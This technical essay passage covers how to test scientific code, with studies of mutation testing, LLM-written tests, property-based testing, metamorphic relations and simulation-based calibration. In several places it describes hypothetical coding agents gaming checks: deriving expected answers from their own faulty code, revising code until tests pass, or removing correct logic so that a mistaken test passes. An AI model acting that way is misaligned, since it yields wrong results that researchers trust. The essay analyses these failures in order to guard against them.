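A test suite that kills 80% of the mutants would also catch 80% of real mistakes, giving a miss rate m of 0.2, only if it detects real wrong programs at the same rate as mutants. Most studies have tested the weaker claim that suites with higher scores tend to detect more real faults.

### Ranking suites and estimating the miss rate

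A mutation score can rank suites perfectly and still give the wrong value for m. In this invented example, each suite detects half as many real errors as its score suggests:

| Suite | Mutants killed | Real errors detected | m according to the score | True m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 45% | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| B | 80% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| C | 60% | 30% | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The correlation between the two percentages is exactly 1, and suite A is best by either measure. But if 60% of programs are correct before testing, the score implies a 94% chance that a program that passes suite A is correct, while the true chance is 73%.

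A scientist can read the mutation score as 1 − m only if the mutants are, on average, as hard to detect as the mistakes the program's author tends to make. The scientist also needs to know how the tool calculated the score. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) reports one score as 26% if mutants in code that no test runs are included, and 41% if they are excluded. The lower figure is the better guide to m, because the suite would also miss real errors in code that no test runs.

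### Studies of tests written by people and older tools

Andrews and two co-authors (2005) concluded in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* that mutants are similar to real faults, while faults planted by hand seem harder to detect than real ones. They found little practical difference between the detection rates for mutants and real faults, which is the kind of evidence an estimate of m needs. But Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) point out in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* that all 38 real faults came from one C program of 5,905 lines. A later study of the same program used a different mutation tool and found only a weak correlation.

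Just and colleagues collected 357 faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. They compared pairs of test suites that were identical except that one had an extra test that detected the fault. If mutants resemble real faults, adding that test should also kill more mutants, and it did in 362 of 480 pairs (75%). Some of this effect came from tests that ran new code. When the extra test ran no new statements, it killed more mutants in only 59% of those pairs.

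For 95 of the faults (27%), the extra test killed no additional mutants. Better mutation rules could have imitated 32 of these faults. The researchers found no suitable rule for the other 63, most of which were wrong algorithms.

They also used automatic tools to generate 35,141 test suites. For each of 194 faults, they compared suites that detected the fault with suites that did not, counting only mutants in code that both suites ran. The suites that detected the fault had significantly higher mutation scores for 182 of the 194. In four of the five programs, mutation score also correlated more closely with fault detection than statement coverage did. However, the researchers did not hold the number of tests per suite fixed. Suites from one tool had 68 tests on average, and those from another had 6,929.

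In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) did hold suite size fixed. They studied 231 faults from the same Java collection and 68 from C programs, and drew thousands of random test suites for each fault. When suite size varied, most correlations between mutation score and fault detection were between 0.35 and 0.75. When all the suites had the same size, the correlations fell to about 0.05–0.20.

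High scores were still useful. The 10% of suites with the highest scores detected the fault significantly more often than random suites of the same size for 138 of the Java faults and 59 of the C faults. On average, their chance of detecting the fault was 11 percentage points higher for Java and 46 points higher for C.

### Why the two studies give different answers

Part of the difference comes from suite size. A larger suite can raise both mutation scores and fault detection, as it can with coverage and fault detection. When Papadakis and colleagues let size vary, their correlations agreed with those of Just and colleagues. But holding size fixed also removes much of the variation in mutation scores. Critics raised the same objection to Inozemtseva and Holmes's study of coverage.

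The test suites being compared also differ more in some studies than in others. Just and colleagues compared pairs of suites that differed in only one test, so even one additional killed mutant was visible. Random suites of the same size can differ in hundreds of tests. Papadakis and colleagues found that only about 1% of mutants behaved much like a given fault, although half of the faults had at least one very close match. If 10 of a program's 1,000 mutants resemble a fault, detecting that fault changes the mutation score by about one percentage point, and differences in which of the other 990 mutants are killed can easily change it by more.

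A surviving mutant can point to a useful missing test even when the overall mutation score is a poor guide to any particular fault. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), an analysis of almost 15 million mutants, supports this. It found that developers who used mutation testing wrote more tests, and that for past high-priority bugs, mutation testing would have reported a surviving mutant that could have helped prevent the bug.

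The weak correlations do not rule out using the score to estimate m, because m is an average over many possible errors. A suite might miss 20% of mutants and 20% of real errors even if nobody could predict which errors it would miss. But neither study tested whether the two rates match. Just and colleagues left equivalent mutants in their scores and did not interpret the absolute values.

### Tests written by language models

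Zhao and colleagues repeated this kind of analysis with 11 language models available in 2025. They ran two of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which gave 13 settings. They used 318 faulty methods (named blocks of code) from 17 Java projects. In each setting, the model wrote one test suite from the faulty version of each method and another from the corrected version, for a total of 8,268 suites and 101,123 tests. A suite counted as detecting a fault if at least one of its tests passed on the corrected version and failed on the faulty one.

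The table shows how closely each measure correlated with the share of faults detected, for suites the models wrote from corrected code. For the first two columns, the researchers drew random groups of 100 methods with their suites, either from all models together or from one model at a time. For the last column, they compared the overall results of the 13 settings.

| Measure | All models together | Within one model | Between models |
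|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 0.37 | Mostly below 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Branch coverage | 0.39 | Mostly below 0.2 | 0.86 |
| Mutation score | 0.48 | Below 0.4 | 0.86 |
| Mutation score, counting only code the tests ran | 0.51 | Below 0.4 | 0.49 |

Models whose test suites killed more mutants usually wrote suites that detected more real faults too, so the mutation score can help someone choose a model. The evidence is limited, because the correlation of 0.86 comes from 13 data points and has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.60 to 0.96. The correlation fell to 0.62 when the researchers pooled the mutants from all methods instead of averaging each method's score.

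Suite size hardly mattered. Across all the models, the correlation between the number of tests and the mutation score was only 0.03. When every suite was limited to ten tests, the between-model correlation for the mutation score fell from 0.86 to 0.83, and the correlation for branch coverage stayed at 0.86. Zhao and colleagues think size mattered so little because a model writes roughly as many tests as a method needs. Earlier studies drew tests at random from a whole project, so larger suites tested more of the project.

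Because the correlations within a model are weak, a high score for one method is little evidence that the suite will detect that method's fault. The correlations don't show whether improving a suite would make it more likely to detect the fault, because each model wrote only one suite for each version of a method. Papadakis and colleagues' results for the highest-scoring suites are better evidence on that question.

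*Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) also found that more tests did not mean a higher mutation score (the correlation was −0.31). Mutation score had a correlation of only 0.11 with line coverage, partly because coverage was close to 100% and had little room to vary. These figures are for mutants rather than real errors, but they are for Python, which is much more common than Java in data analysis.

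### When the code may already be wrong

The correlations in the table apply only when a model writes tests from correct code. When the models wrote them from the faulty versions, coverage was weakly correlated with fault detection in all three comparisons.

One reason is that a model can treat a fault as intended behaviour. For example, a faulty Java method was supposed to check whether two pieces of text had the same content, but it returned "false" when they were stored as different types. A model given this code wrote a test requiring "false", but wrote one requiring "true" when given the corrected code.

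In the trial, an agent could easily leave out the line that recodes −9 and then work out its expected answers from the faulty code. For the seven participants with uneven scores, its test would require a difference of −3.5 and a standard error of 5.81. The faulty program would pass with 100% coverage. The test would also kill mutants that reverse the subtraction, use medians or divide the variances by n, so the mutation score could be 100% too. The correct program, which returns 2.0, would fail the test.

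Mutation testing cannot reveal this kind of error because it uses only tests that pass on the original program. A good test that requires 2.0 fails on the faulty program, so the procedure excludes it even though it exposes the error. Zhao and colleagues therefore did not calculate mutation scores for the suites written from faulty code.

Coverage and mutation scores are more informative when people already trust the code and want tests to catch later mistakes. MHCflurry's developers were in this position when they moved it to another library, because they could compare its predictions with those of released models. A new analysis has no trusted version to compare with. If 60% of new programs are correct, an agent that writes tests from its own code starts from a wrong program 40% of the time. Tests written from a specification, without access to the code, would avoid copying the code's errors,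 but Zhao and colleagues did not study them.

### Evidence on research code

None of these studies tests whether mutation scores predict the detection of real errors in statistical analyses or simulations. The closest evidence comes from Commons Math, a numerical library and one of the five programs that Just and colleagues studied. For 38 of its 106 faults (36%), the test that detected the fault killed no additional mutants. In the other four programs, the share was 23%.

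Two of these 38 faults could easily occur in research code. In one, the program had to calculate (2π)^(−d/2), which is part of the formula for a normal distribution in d dimensions. Java drops the fraction when it divides whole numbers, so for d = 3 the program used an exponent of −1 instead of −1.5 and got 0.159 instead of 0.063. A test with an even d would pass. In the other, the program checked whether either of two numbers was zero by multiplying them and checking whether the product was zero. If both numbers are as small as 10⁻²⁰⁰, the computer rounds their product to zero, and the program wrongly concludes that one of them is zero. Just and colleagues thought a new mutation rule could imitate the first fault, but considered faults like the second a general limitation of mutation testing.

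Shulepov studied real research code but measured how often existing checks detected deliberate changes, not real errors. Some of those changes leave a program valid, so his detection rate isn't a useful estimate of 1 − m.

### Using the mutation score in the formula

Suppose code has a 0.6 chance of being correct before testing (c = 0.6) and the test suite kills 80% of mutants. If we treat this mutation score as 1 − m, then m = 0.2, and the chance that the code is correct after it passes is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4), or about 0.88.

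Now suppose a third of wrong programs contain wrong-analysis errors, meaning that the code correctly carries out an analysis that does not answer the research question. No test of the code catches these errors. If the suite catches 80% of the other wrong programs, m is 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.2, or 0.47, and the chance of correctness after a pass falls to 0.76. Even a suite that caught all the other wrong programs would raise it only to 0.82. I made up the one-third figure, but any substantial share of such errors limits what better tests can achieve.

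The figure of 0.88 also assumes that mutants resemble the remaining errors. Suppose that 36% of wrong programs have faults that no mutant imitates, as in Commons Math, and that the suite catches 80% of the rest. The chance of correctness would be about 0.75 if the suite caught none of the faults that mutants don't imitate, and 0.92 if it caught all of them. Estimating the score from a random sample of 100 mutants matters less, since it gives a 95% range of about 0.84 to 0.93 for the chance of correctness.

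A third assumption is that nobody revised the code against the same tests. If an agent revised its program until every test passed, then m, the chance that an incorrect program passes, is 1 no matter how many mutants the suite kills. If 60% of such programs are correct, a program that passes still has a 60% chance of being correct.

A research group can check whether mutants resemble its own mistakes by putting past errors back into its programs and running the tests. Suppose a suite kills 80% of mutants but detects only 12 of 20 past errors. Then 0.4 is a better estimate of m than 0.2, and the chance of correctness after a pass is 0.79 instead of 0.88. The group should leave out any tests that it wrote in response to those errors, because they would make the suite look better than it is. With only 20 errors, the 95% confidence interval for m is wide, about 0.2 to 0.6. The estimate is probably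 also too low, because the group can only use errors that somebody noticed.

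## Checks derived from a specification

When an agent works out expected answers from its own code, a fault in the code can end up in the tests. A specification-based check comes from a general requirement on the program, such as "a missing score must not affect the result". These checks don't need a stored answer for each input, so they can run on thousands of invented inputs, and some can run on the real data.

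### Property-based testing

A property is a rule that must hold for every valid input. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a property-based test as a generator that draws valid inputs at random and an oracle that checks the property on each input and its output. The Python library Hypothesis runs such tests on 100 inputs by default. When an input fails the test, Hypothesis searches for a smaller one that also fails, because a small example is easier to understand.

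In the trial, the difference between the two means can never be larger than the gap between the highest and lowest valid scores. This test checks that rule on small random tables, using a short helper function, `make_tables`, to build them:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

score = st.integers(0, 20) | st.just(-9)
arm = st.lists(score, min_size=1, max_size=4).filter(lambda s: max(s) >= 0)

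@given(arm, arm)
def test_difference_within_range(treated, control):
    people, scores = make_tables(treated, control)
    diff, se = analyse(people, scores)
    valid = [s for s in treated + control if s != -9]
    assert abs(diff) <= max(valid) - min(valid) + 1e-9
```

The program without its recoding line fails this test. For example, if the treated scores are 0 and −9 and the only control score is 0, the difference must be 0, but the program returns −4.5. The program that recodes −9 only in the treated arm also fails, although it passed both the four-row test and the test with uneven scores.

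The property is still only a partial check. A program that uses medians satisfies it, and so does one that always returns 0. Naziri and colleagues give the example of testing a sorting function by checking that its output is in order. A function that loses some elements can pass this check, so the test must also check that the output contains the same elements as the input.

The generator matters as much as the rule. If the generator drew only scores from 0 to 20, the program without recoding would pass no matter how many tables were tested.

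### Properties written by agents

People have long found it hard to think of good properties, and several groups have tried having coding agents propose them. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) ran an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 on 100 Python packages. The agent read a module's code and documentation, proposed properties that the code was meant to have, and tested them with Hypothesis. When a test failed, the agent decided whether the code or the test was wrong.

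It wrote 984 bug reports. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 reports from the 80% that a model had scored highest, and judged 28 (56%) to be valid bugs and 16 (32%) to be worth reporting. The two often disagreed before discussing their judgements. Of the 21 reports with a perfect score on a later scoring scheme, 18 were valid. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes the model, but maintainers of the packages merged patches for three of the bugs.

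One of those bugs was in NumPy's function for drawing random numbers from the Wald distribution. The numbers should never be negative, but some were because of numerical cancellation. In another case, the agent reasonably assumed that a function for the date of Easter should always return a Sunday. The maintainers replied that the other days were intended and came from a difference between calendar systems, though they agreed that this was confusing.

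Naziri and colleagues ran the same agent with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on ten large programs, including PyTorch, the database PostgreSQL and the compiler GCC. They examined 30 of the 627 distinct failures and found that only 9 (30%) were real faults. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. One real fault was in a PyTorch function for Hermite polynomials, which are common in physics. The function's results did not satisfy the recurrence formula in its documentation.

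The researchers sent the programs' maintainers 180 reports from the agent's tests, of which 44 duplicated other people's reports. Maintainers had confirmed 65 of the remaining 136 and rejected 3, and the rest were awaiting a response. Agents can find real faults in heavily used software, but someone has to separate these from false alarms before anyone changes the code.

Reports from real packages don't show how many faults an agent misses. To measure that, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 365 faults into 40 Python libraries for *PBT-Bench*. They designed the faults so that ordinary random inputs would almost never trigger them. The agent had to learn from the documentation which unusual inputs to generate. When told to write property-based tests, the models found between 42.1% and 83.4% of the faults, and Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2%. Without that instruction, Opus 4.8 tended to stop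 after exposing one fault, even when the library contained several.

*Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared properties from two sources on 25 applications that coding agents had built from written requirements. One agent wrote properties from the code alone. The other wrote a first set of properties from the requirements before opening the code, then used the code to look for inputs that might break them. Both agents used Claude Opus 5.

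| Source of the properties | Tests | Possible bugs found | Found by this agent only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements first, then code | 566 | 126 | 56 |
| Code only | 1,384 | 113 | 43 |

The agent that saw only the code was better at finding inputs that the program handled badly, such as malformed or oversized values. The agent that started from the requirements found more wrong calculations and steps in the wrong order. If code applies a wrong rule consistently, it will pass every test derived from that code, so the error can be found only by checking the code against the requirements.

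A separate reviewing agent, also based on Claude Opus 5, decided which failures were bugs, so the counts are less certain than those confirmed by maintainers. The two testing agents' instructions also differed in other ways. In another comparison with more closely matched instructions, rules from the requirements alone exposed fewer bugs than rules from the code alone. Using both seems to work best, although the programs tested were applications rather than data analyses.

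### Metamorphic relations

A metamorphic relation states how the output must change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. According to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed testing with such relations in 1998 as a way around the oracle problem. The tester runs the program on the original and changed inputs and compares the outputs, so one relation can check any number of inputs without a known answer for any of them.

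If someone adds 5 to every real score in the trial and leaves the −9s alone, both means must rise by 5 and the difference must stay at 2.0. Without its recoding line, the program reports a difference of 1.54 on the original data. After the change, its treated mean is (97 × 18 − 3 × 9)/100 = 17.19 and its control mean is (99 × 16 − 9)/100 = 15.75, so the difference falls to 1.44. That shift reveals the fault on the real data, even to someone who doesn't know that the right answer is 2.0.

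*Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) defines a metamorphic relation as a necessary property of the algorithm. A violation therefore shows that the program has a bug, but a program can satisfy the relation and still be wrong. If three scores were missing in each arm, the program without recoding would report 1.94 both before and after the change. Different relations catch different faults:

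| Change to the real data | Correct effect on the difference | No recoding of −9 | Recoding in the treated arm only | Medians instead of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 5 to every real score | None | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Swap the two arm labels | Changes sign | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Add a treated participant with −9 | None | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Add 1 to one real treated score | Rises by 1/97 | Caught | Missed | Caught |

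The last relation works because each score should count for exactly 1/97 of the treated mean. Without the recoding, it counts for 1/100. With medians, adding 1 to a whole-number score either leaves the difference unchanged or raises it by 1.

Relations can be wrong. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) points out that people usually guess them, extract them from existing material or crowd-source them, so their validity is uncertain. Optimisation is an exception because mathematical theory supplies many provably valid relations. For example, relaxing a constraint can never raise the lowest possible cost. In most research code, someone has to justify each relation from the definition of the analysis.

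### Checks on the real data

A run-time data check is a condition that the program tests on the real data each time it runs, stopping if the condition fails. The trial program could include these checks, after the line that recodes −9:

```python
assert people["id"].is_unique and scores["id"].is_unique
assert set(people["arm"]) == {"treated", "control"}
data = people.merge(scores, on="id", how="inner")
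assert len(data) == 200
assert data["score"].dropna().between(0, 20).all()
assert data["score"].isna().sum() == 4
```

The first line stops the program if someone has combined two copies of the score table, and the second catches the misspelt label "treatd". The row count catches an id with a stray space, which would leave only 199 rows after the join. If the recoding line is missing, the range check finds a −9. If the program turns missing scores into zeros, the zeros pass the range check, but the final count of missing scores is 0 instead of 4.

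These checks test little of the calculation that follows. A program that uses medians passes all of them, and so does one that attaches scores to the wrong participants. The checks can also interfere with tests based on metamorphic relations. For example, adding 5 to a score of 16 gives 21, which is outside the permitted range. Halving every real score avoids this problem and must halve the difference.

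The expected counts must come from somewhere other than the program. The essay *Writing scientific code using agents* recommends reading the original papers and documentation to find numbers that must be true, such as how many sequences a genetics pipeline should produce, and asserting them in the full pipeline. In the Moorfields study, a check for 5,978 eyes would have stopped the seven runs that included only 5,794. But if an agent had copied the expected count from its own output, the check would have required 5,794 and missed the error.

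The same essay suggests writing a separate, very readable program for a small part of the data, checking it carefully, and comparing its results with those of the full pipeline. The comparison detects some calculation errors that checks on counts and ranges cannot.

### Manufactured solutions and the order of convergence

Realistic simulations seldom have an exact answer to compare with, but a tester can choose an answer and build a problem around it. This is the method of manufactured solutions:

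1. Choose a formula for the solution.
2. Put it into the equation and work out which extra term would make it exactly right.
3. Run the program with that extra term and compare its output with the chosen formula.

In the earlier drug example, the patient loses the drug at an hourly rate equal to the amount present. Suppose the tester wants the amount after t hours to be 1 + t² mg. That amount grows by 2t mg per hour while the patient loses 1 + t² mg per hour, so a drip must supply 2t + 1 + t² = (1 + t)² mg per hour. With this drip, the right answer after one hour is exactly 2 mg.

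The program will not return exactly 2 because its time steps are not infinitely small. The tester therefore measures how quickly the error shrinks. For many methods, the error is roughly proportional to hᵖ, where h is the step size and p is the method's order of convergence. Halving the step divides the error by 2ᵖ, so

observed order = log₂(error at step h / error at step h/2).

If the errors are 0.040 and 0.010, the ratio is 4 and the observed order is 2. The tester then compares this order with the one theory predicts for the method.

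The simple method in the drug program should have order 1. With the manufactured drip, its error is 0.0651 mg for a step of 0.1 hours and 0.0321 mg for a step of 0.05 hours, which gives an observed order of 1.02. If a wrong constant makes the simulated patient lose the drug 1% too fast, the errors are 0.0152 mg for a step of 0.01 hours and 0.0121 mg for a step of 0.005 hours. Both are less than 1% of the right answer, so a test with a 1% tolerance would pass. But the observed order is 0.33 instead of 1, because the error levels off at about 0.009 mg as the step shrinks.

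A tester can also estimate the order without a known answer by running the program with three step sizes. In the original drug problem, steps of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025 hours give 0.3487, 0.3585 and 0.3632 mg. The first change is about twice the second, so the order is again about 1. This is weaker evidence, because a program with the wrong loss rate also converges at order 1, but to the wrong answer.

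The chosen solution has to be complicated enough to test the method. With 1 + t instead of 1 + t², the method would be exact for any step size, so there would be no error to measure. The steps also have to be small enough for the expected pattern to appear, but not so small that rounding errors dominate. Even a perfect result shows only that the program solves the stated equation, not that the equation describes the patient.

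### Simulated data with a known answer

Statistical programs allow a similar approach. The tester chooses the true values, simulates data from them and checks whether the program recovers them.

Suppose a tester simulates trials with a true difference of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 3 in each arm, then replaces three treated scores and one control score with −9. A correct program's estimates will vary because each simulated trial has different participants. With a standard error of 0.43, about 95% of them will fall between 1.2 and 2.8. The program without recoding gives 1.54 on average, so one simulated trial would probably not expose it. Over 1,000 trials, however, a correct program's average estimate should be within about 0.03 of 2.0.

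The same simulations can check the standard error. About 95% of the program's 95% confidence intervals should contain 2.0. If the program counts every score twice, its estimates are still right on average, but only about 83% of its intervals contain 2.0.

The simulator has to reproduce both the features that might cause problems, such as the −9s here, and the way the study assigned people to its arms.

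### Data with no effect

If the true effect is zero, a statistical test with a 5% significance level should find an effect in about 5% of datasets. A scientist can create such datasets from the trial by shuffling the arm labels, which removes any real link between the arm and the score. In 1,000 shuffled datasets, a correct program should report a significant difference in about 50, usually between 36 and 64. The program that counts every score twice would report one in about 170.

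This check does not catch the program that leaves the −9s unrecoded. Shuffling spreads these values randomly over the two arms, so they add noise but favour neither arm, and the false-positive rate stays close to 5%.

Eklund and two co-authors published a well-known check of this kind in 2016, testing software for functional MRI, which measures brain activity. *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* describes how they took public scans of people at rest and analysed them as if the people had been following various schedules of tasks. Any effect of the supposed tasks was therefore false. They measured the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false finding anywhere in the brain.

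Standard methods that judge the height of a peak in activity gave acceptable error rates, but methods that judge the size of a cluster of active points did not when the threshold for including a point was low. The cluster methods estimate how large clusters become by chance, using approximations that become inaccurate at low thresholds. A program could implement the published formulas perfectly and still fail a check of its error rates, so tests that compare its output with those formulas would not reveal the problem.

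The study started a long dispute. *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* calls the failure at low thresholds well known and consistent with the theory. *Cluster failure*, a commentary on the study by Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), points out that the results also depend heavily on the resolution to which the software resamples the scans. In *Cluster failure revisited*, Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) answered their critics and examined further task designs and the effect of physiological noise. Because the false-positive rate depends on the combination of software, settings and data, scientists should measure it with the settings they plan to use.

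### Simulation-based calibration

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of a parameter is before anyone sees the data. It combines the prior with the data to produce a posterior distribution, and most programs represent this by a large set of random draws. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, introduced a general way to check those draws:

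1. Draw a true value for the parameter from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset using that value.
3. Run the program on the dataset and collect, say, 99 posterior draws.
4. Count how many of the draws are smaller than the true value. This count is the rank, and it can be any number from 0 to 99.
5. Repeat all this many times and plot how often each rank occurs.

If the program is correct, every rank should be equally likely. Many true values could have produced a given dataset, and the posterior describes how likely each one is. So, among all simulations that produce that dataset, the true values follow the same distribution as the program's draws. The true value and the 99 independent draws are then 100 numbers from one distribution, so the true value has a 1% chance of being the smallest, a 1% chance of being the second smallest, and so on.

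With 1,000 repetitions and the ranks grouped into ten equal bins, each bin should contain about 100 ranks, usually between 80 and 120. The shape of the plot suggests what is wrong. If the posterior is too narrow, the true value falls above or below most of the draws too often, so the end bins are too full. If it is too wide, the middle bins are too full, and if it is biased in one direction, the plot tilts. In a Bayesian version of the trial analysis with a wide prior, counting every score twice would put about 180 ranks in each end bin.

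Successive draws from most Bayesian programs resemble each other, so the tester keeps only draws far enough apart to be nearly independent. The method also takes a lot of computing time because the program must run hundreds of times. *The Three Hundred Project* (2026) used 200 simulated datasets to check a method for estimating how fast the universe is expanding. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) describes a faster check that compares the posterior with the true value in one simulated dataset, but warns that even a correct program can appear to fail it.

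Calibration can also miss serious faults. A program passes if it ignores the data and returns draws from the prior, because the true value comes from the prior too. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, found that earlier versions of the method could never detect this fault. They recommend also ranking quantities that depend on the data, especially the likelihood, which measures how well a parameter value explains the data. The true value usually explains the data simulated from it better than random draws from the prior do, so the ranks are no longer uniform, which reveals the fault.

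### The bayesm samplers

One of the projects in OpenAI's field report shows what calibration can add to other tests. Marketing researchers use the R package bayesm to study how people choose between products. A researcher at the University of Chicago and an OpenAI employee had GPT-5.2 rewrite parts of it in Rust. To accept the rewrite, they required its posterior means to be within 0.25 posterior standard deviations of the original package's, and the rewrite met that requirement.

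They then had agents add two faster methods for producing posterior draws, HMC and NUTS, which the original package doesn't offer. The posterior should be the same whichever method produces the draws, so the developers compared the new methods' posterior means with those from the older method. In a model of consumer choice, the largest gap for NUTS was 0.095 standard deviations, well within the limit.

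The new code had two faults. Both methods should take large steps for parameters with wide posteriors and small steps for those with narrow ones, but the code did the opposite. This did little harm in the choice model, where all the posteriors had similar widths. In another model, one parameter's posterior was about nine times wider than the others, and the draws failed standard convergence checks.

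Simulation-based calibration exposed the second fault, which was in how NUTS constructs its path from one draw to the next. The ranks were clearly tilted for a covariance parameter, which describes how preferences vary among people. The developers had compared only the average preferences. After they corrected the calculation, the ranks were consistent with a uniform distribution. The developers then checked every corrected method with 500 to 1,000 simulated datasets per model.

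The earlier comparison was still useful. A program that returned draws from the prior could have passed the calibration check on its parameters, but its posterior means would probably have been far from the older method's.

### Measuring what a property detects

A property can be true and still detect few errors. In the study of finite element code, overly general checks contributed to 70.3% of the wrong submissions. Running the properties on mutants shows how much they detect. *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023) used mutants that each break one particular property. If a test meant to check that property kills none of its mutants, it doesn't check the property.

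The trial's range property kills only one of the four non-equivalent mutants, the one that omits recoding. The four-row test also scores 25%, but it kills a different mutant. The relation that adds 1 to one treated score kills three of the four when run on the real data. The remaining mutant divides the variances by n instead of n − 1. Copying every participant in the four-row table under a new id kills it, because the standard error should shrink by a factor of √3 but the mutant shrinks it by √2.

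Ravi and Coblenz (2025) studied tests of real software in *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python* and found that some of the simplest were the most effective. Tests that looked for exceptions, checked types or checked whether an item was in a collection were over 19 times more effective at finding mutants than other property-based tests. This may not hold for silent errors, because a wrong mean is still a number and raises no exception. They also found that 76% of the detected mutants were caught within the first 20 inputs, so a better property or generator will often help more than a longer run.

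*Oracles That Cannot Fail* examined four program modules that already had hand-written tests. Of 366 mutants, the property-based tests killed only three that the hand-written tests had missed. But each property-based test killed 6 to 33 times as many mutants as each hand-written one. Property-based tests may therefore be most valuable for new code with few tests.

Properties written by language models vary just as much. *Towards LLM-assisted High-Quality Property Generation for Solidity Smart Contracts* (2026) reports that for some programs, every model and prompt produced either properties that did not run or properties that killed no mutants.

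### What a formal proof leaves open

A formal proof uses logical steps, which a computer can check, to show that a program meets its specification on every allowed input. It therefore avoids the weakness Dijkstra saw in testing, which leaves some inputs unchecked. But the proof doesn't show that the specification itself is right. If the specification requires only that a sorting function return a list in order, someone can prove that a function is correct even if it always returns an empty list.

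If the trial's specification never mentions −9, someone could similarly prove that the program that doesn't recode it correctly computes the difference between the two means. A proof also depends on its assumptions about the computer and the libraries. The one-pass and two-pass formulas for the variance are equal in exact arithmetic, so a proof that leaves out rounding would also hold for the version that returned −170.67 instead of 30.

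Proofs are still valuable because a person can concentrate on reading the specification, which can be much shorter than the code. But a proof, like a perfect test suite, cannot detect code that correctly carries out the wrong analysis.

### Specifications that repeat a misreading

If one model writes the specification, the code and the properties, all three can contain the same mistake. Suppose an agent wrongly treats −9 as a real score. Its range check would allow scores from −9 to 20, and its metamorphic relation would add 5 to every entry in the score column, including the −9s.

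The program without recoding passes this check, because its difference is 1.54 both before and after the change. The correct program fails because it no longer recognises the missing scores once they become −4, so its difference falls from 2.0 to 1.54. An agent that trusted the relation would then remove the recoding from the correct program to make it pass.

A second model with the same incomplete instructions could repeat the misreading. The data's documentation or a person who knows how the clinics recorded their scores would be a better source. Shukla and colleagues had their agent keep its rules in a separate plain-language file, so that people could review them without reading the code or the tests. In the trial, that file might contain the rule "adding 5 to every entry, including −9, must not change the difference", which the statistician could see at once was wrong.

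## Correct code that implements the wrong analysis

In a wrong-analysis error, the code correctly carries out an analysis that doesn't answer the research question. Checks that compare code with its specification can't find the mistake, because the specification contains it too.

### Why the tests pass

Whether an analysis is the right one depends on the estimand. To define it, a researcher has to specify which people the study is about, what it compares, which outcome it measures, and how it handles people whose outcome is missing. In the trial, the estimand might be the difference in mean week 12 score between offering the treatment to all such patients and offering it to none.

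The trial program averages only the people who have a score, so it estimates something slightly different. People who did badly may have stopped attending. Scores run from 0 to 20, so the four missing scores could put the difference among all 200 participants between 1.52 and 2.32. That range is narrow enough to ignore, but if 30 treated scores were missing, the difference could be negative.

Tests of the code do not reveal this kind of mismatch, for a simple reason:

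1. A test compares the program's output with the answer that some analysis, A, gives for the test data.
2. The program carries out A correctly.
3. The program therefore passes, whether or not A answers the research question.

More tests don't help if their expected answers also come from the wrong analysis. Mutation testing doesn't help either, because it changes the code without checking whether the analysis fits the research question. If a mutation turned the wrong analysis into the right one, a good test suite would fail, and the tool would count the mutant as killed and raise the mutation score.

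### A trial that assigned whole clinics

Suppose the trial took place at ten clinics with 20 participants each, and the researchers assigned five whole clinics to the treatment and five to the control. People at the same clinic see the same staff and often live near each other, so their scores are slightly alike. Say the correlation between the scores of two people at the same clinic is 0.05, which means differences between clinics account for 5% of the variance.

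The program's standard error treats all the scores as independent. If one score has variance σ², the sum of 20 independent scores has variance 20σ². With the correlation, each of the 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs of people adds another 0.05σ², or 19σ² altogether. The total is 39σ², which is 1.95 times as large. In general, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (n − 1)ρ,

where n is the number of people per clinic and ρ is the correlation. The correct standard error is √1.95, or about 1.4, times the one the program reports.

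In this version of the trial, the scores vary more than in the earlier examples, so the program reports a standard error of 0.80.

| | Ignoring clinics | Allowing for clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Standard error | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| z (difference divided by standard error) | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| p-value | 0.012 | 0.073 |

Most researchers would call the result significant if they ignored the clinics, but not if they allowed for them. Even the p-value of 0.073 is too low, because ten clinics give little information about how much clinics vary. A method that accounts for this gives about 0.11. If the treatment had no effect, the program would report a significant difference in about 16% of trials like this one instead of 5%.

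Every test still passes. A check of the standard error in the four-row test would require 1.41, which is the right answer for four unrelated people. A correct program, which allowed for clinics, would probably stop with an error on both the four-row test and the test with uneven scores. The four-row table has only one clinic in each arm, so it can't show how much clinics in the same arm differ, and the test with uneven scores has no clinic column. An agent told to make all the tests pass might then put the wrong formula back.

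### Simulated data with and without clinics

This argument doesn't seem to apply to simulated data, because the expected answer comes from the simulator and not from analysis A. If the simulator gives each clinic its own random shift that accounts for 5% of the variance, only about 84% of the program's 95% confidence intervals will contain the true difference. A few hundred simulated trials would be enough to show that something is wrong.

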